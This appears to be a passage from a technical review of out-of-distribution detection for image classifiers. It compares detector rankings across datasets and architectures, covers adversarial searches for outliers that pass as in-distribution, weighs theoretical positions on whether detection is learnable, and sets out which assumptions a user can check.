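The best detector depends on the outliers. With ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.90 on Textures and 0.64 on iNaturalist, according to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). The ranking reverses between the two datasets, because the maximum softmax probability has 0.82 on Textures and 0.88 on iNaturalist. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a score based on class centres did better on far outliers but worse on SSB-hard in every setting tested. The theory predicts such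 reversals whenever two detectors have the same false alarm rate and flag different inputs.

The best detector also depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, tuning them only on ID data. On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best against near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best against far ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores often measured the error in reconstructing an input's features from a few main directions. They also describe an earlier comparison in which no detector was best for all 56 ImageNet networks tested, which had the same architecture but different training.

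They then tried to use ID data to predict which detectors would work well. Their predictor uses eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of training to pull each class's features towards a single point and align these points with the classifier's weights. After training on networks with one convolutional architecture, it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for networks with another. The performance gap between the best score on this shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

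Part of that gain comes from taking the best of eight. On near outliers, the average shortfall was 2.08 for the fixed choice, 1.46 for the best of a random shortlist of the same size, and 0.93 for the best of the recommended shortlist. A user would still have to pick one of the eight without seeing outliers. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the recommended shortlists did about as well as random ones.

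### Searching for outliers that pass

Yoon and colleagues searched 14 detectors for generated house numbers that pass as ID, using the search described earlier for outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, six of the detectors had an AUC of at least 0.993 on ordinary house numbers. On the images the search found, their AUCs ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

The Mahalanobis detector had the lowest AUC, at 0.17. Some of its settings had been tuned on other images from the same outlier set, so its original 0.993 partly reflected performance on familiar outliers. Robustness to one kind of search doesn't guarantee robustness to another. ATOM, which trains against deliberately altered outliers, kept an AUC of 0.99 when the search could change each pixel only slightly, but fell to 0.62 on the generated house numbers.

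These detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't cover the newest methods. The search resembles the choice of a worst-case domain in the impossibility theorems, but it covers only pictures of house numbers. Even there, it found outliers missed by detectors with nearly perfect test results.

### Is the task impossible, or are the methods wrong?

Fang and colleagues conclude from their theorems that nobody should expect a universal detector. Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful that real data satisfy benign conditions under which detection is learnable. Li and colleagues reject the idea that detection is fundamentally difficult and blame the use of classifiers trained for another task.

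The reversals in ranking and the failure of fitted detectors on new outlier sets support Fang and colleagues' practical advice. But neither finding shows that outliers in a particular application are as varied as the total space allows. A factory camera, for example, may record only a few kinds of fault.

Garov and Chaudhuri's view fits the results on clearly different images. Frozen DINOv2 features separated specialised datasets from other image types almost perfectly, as expected if the two groups lie some distance apart in feature space. On ImageNet, a detector fitted to some outlier sets also did slightly better on new outlier sets than an unfitted one, so those sets have something in common. But the near-OOD results show little sign of benign conditions, and the CIFAR-100 detectors got worse after fitting.

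The oracle and the true outlier names support Li and colleagues' claim that good detectors often exist. But both use knowledge of the outliers, so they don't show that a learner could find those detectors from ID data. In the missing-number problem, every domain also had a perfect detector, but no learner could find it with a fixed sample size.

The three positions therefore conflict less than they appear to. Classifiers discard information that would help detect outliers, and broader pretraining restores some of it. Detection still depends on which differences count, and the near-OOD results suggest that determining this requires information about the outliers, from examples, names or assumptions.

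### Which assumptions can a user check?

ID data alone can test some of the assumptions behind the guarantees, but most of those about misses concern inputs the user hasn't seen.

| Assumption | What it supports | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs haven't changed since calibration | Limit on false alarms | Label a random sample of recent inputs |
| Outliers are more than τ from ID inputs | Few misses by distance-based detectors | One closer outlier disproves it |
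| The outlier density is smooth or bounded | Limits on misses | None from ID data |
| One score suits several kinds of outlier | Learning under AUC | Compare detectors fitted to each kind and to a mixture |
| The true labelling rule belongs to a known class | PQ and TDS guarantees | Labelled test inputs can disprove it |

The first check is the easiest. Suppose the false alarm limit is 5% and people confirm 1,000 randomly chosen recent inputs as ID. The detector should have flagged about 50 of them. If it flagged 80, chance probably doesn't explain the excess, and the user should recalibrate.

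A user can estimate from held-out ID data how many false alarms a given τ would cause, but needs outliers to test whether τ is small enough for the distance assumption to hold. If none of 300 random outliers from one source lies within τ of the ID examples, the user can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of outliers from that source do, but this bound doesn't extend to other sources.

A user with examples of several kinds of outlier can also check for the conflict that prevents learning under AUC. Suppose separate detectors reach AUCs of 0.95 on corrupted scans and 0.93 on scans of a new disease, an average of 0.94, but the best single detector of the same type reaches only 0.80 on an equal mixture of the two. Then, apart from estimation error, any single detector must fall at least 0.14 short of the best AUC on one of the two kinds, and more ID data won't help. If the best single detector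 reaches 0.94 instead, these two kinds of outlier don't conflict, although a learner without examples of them might still fail to find that detector.
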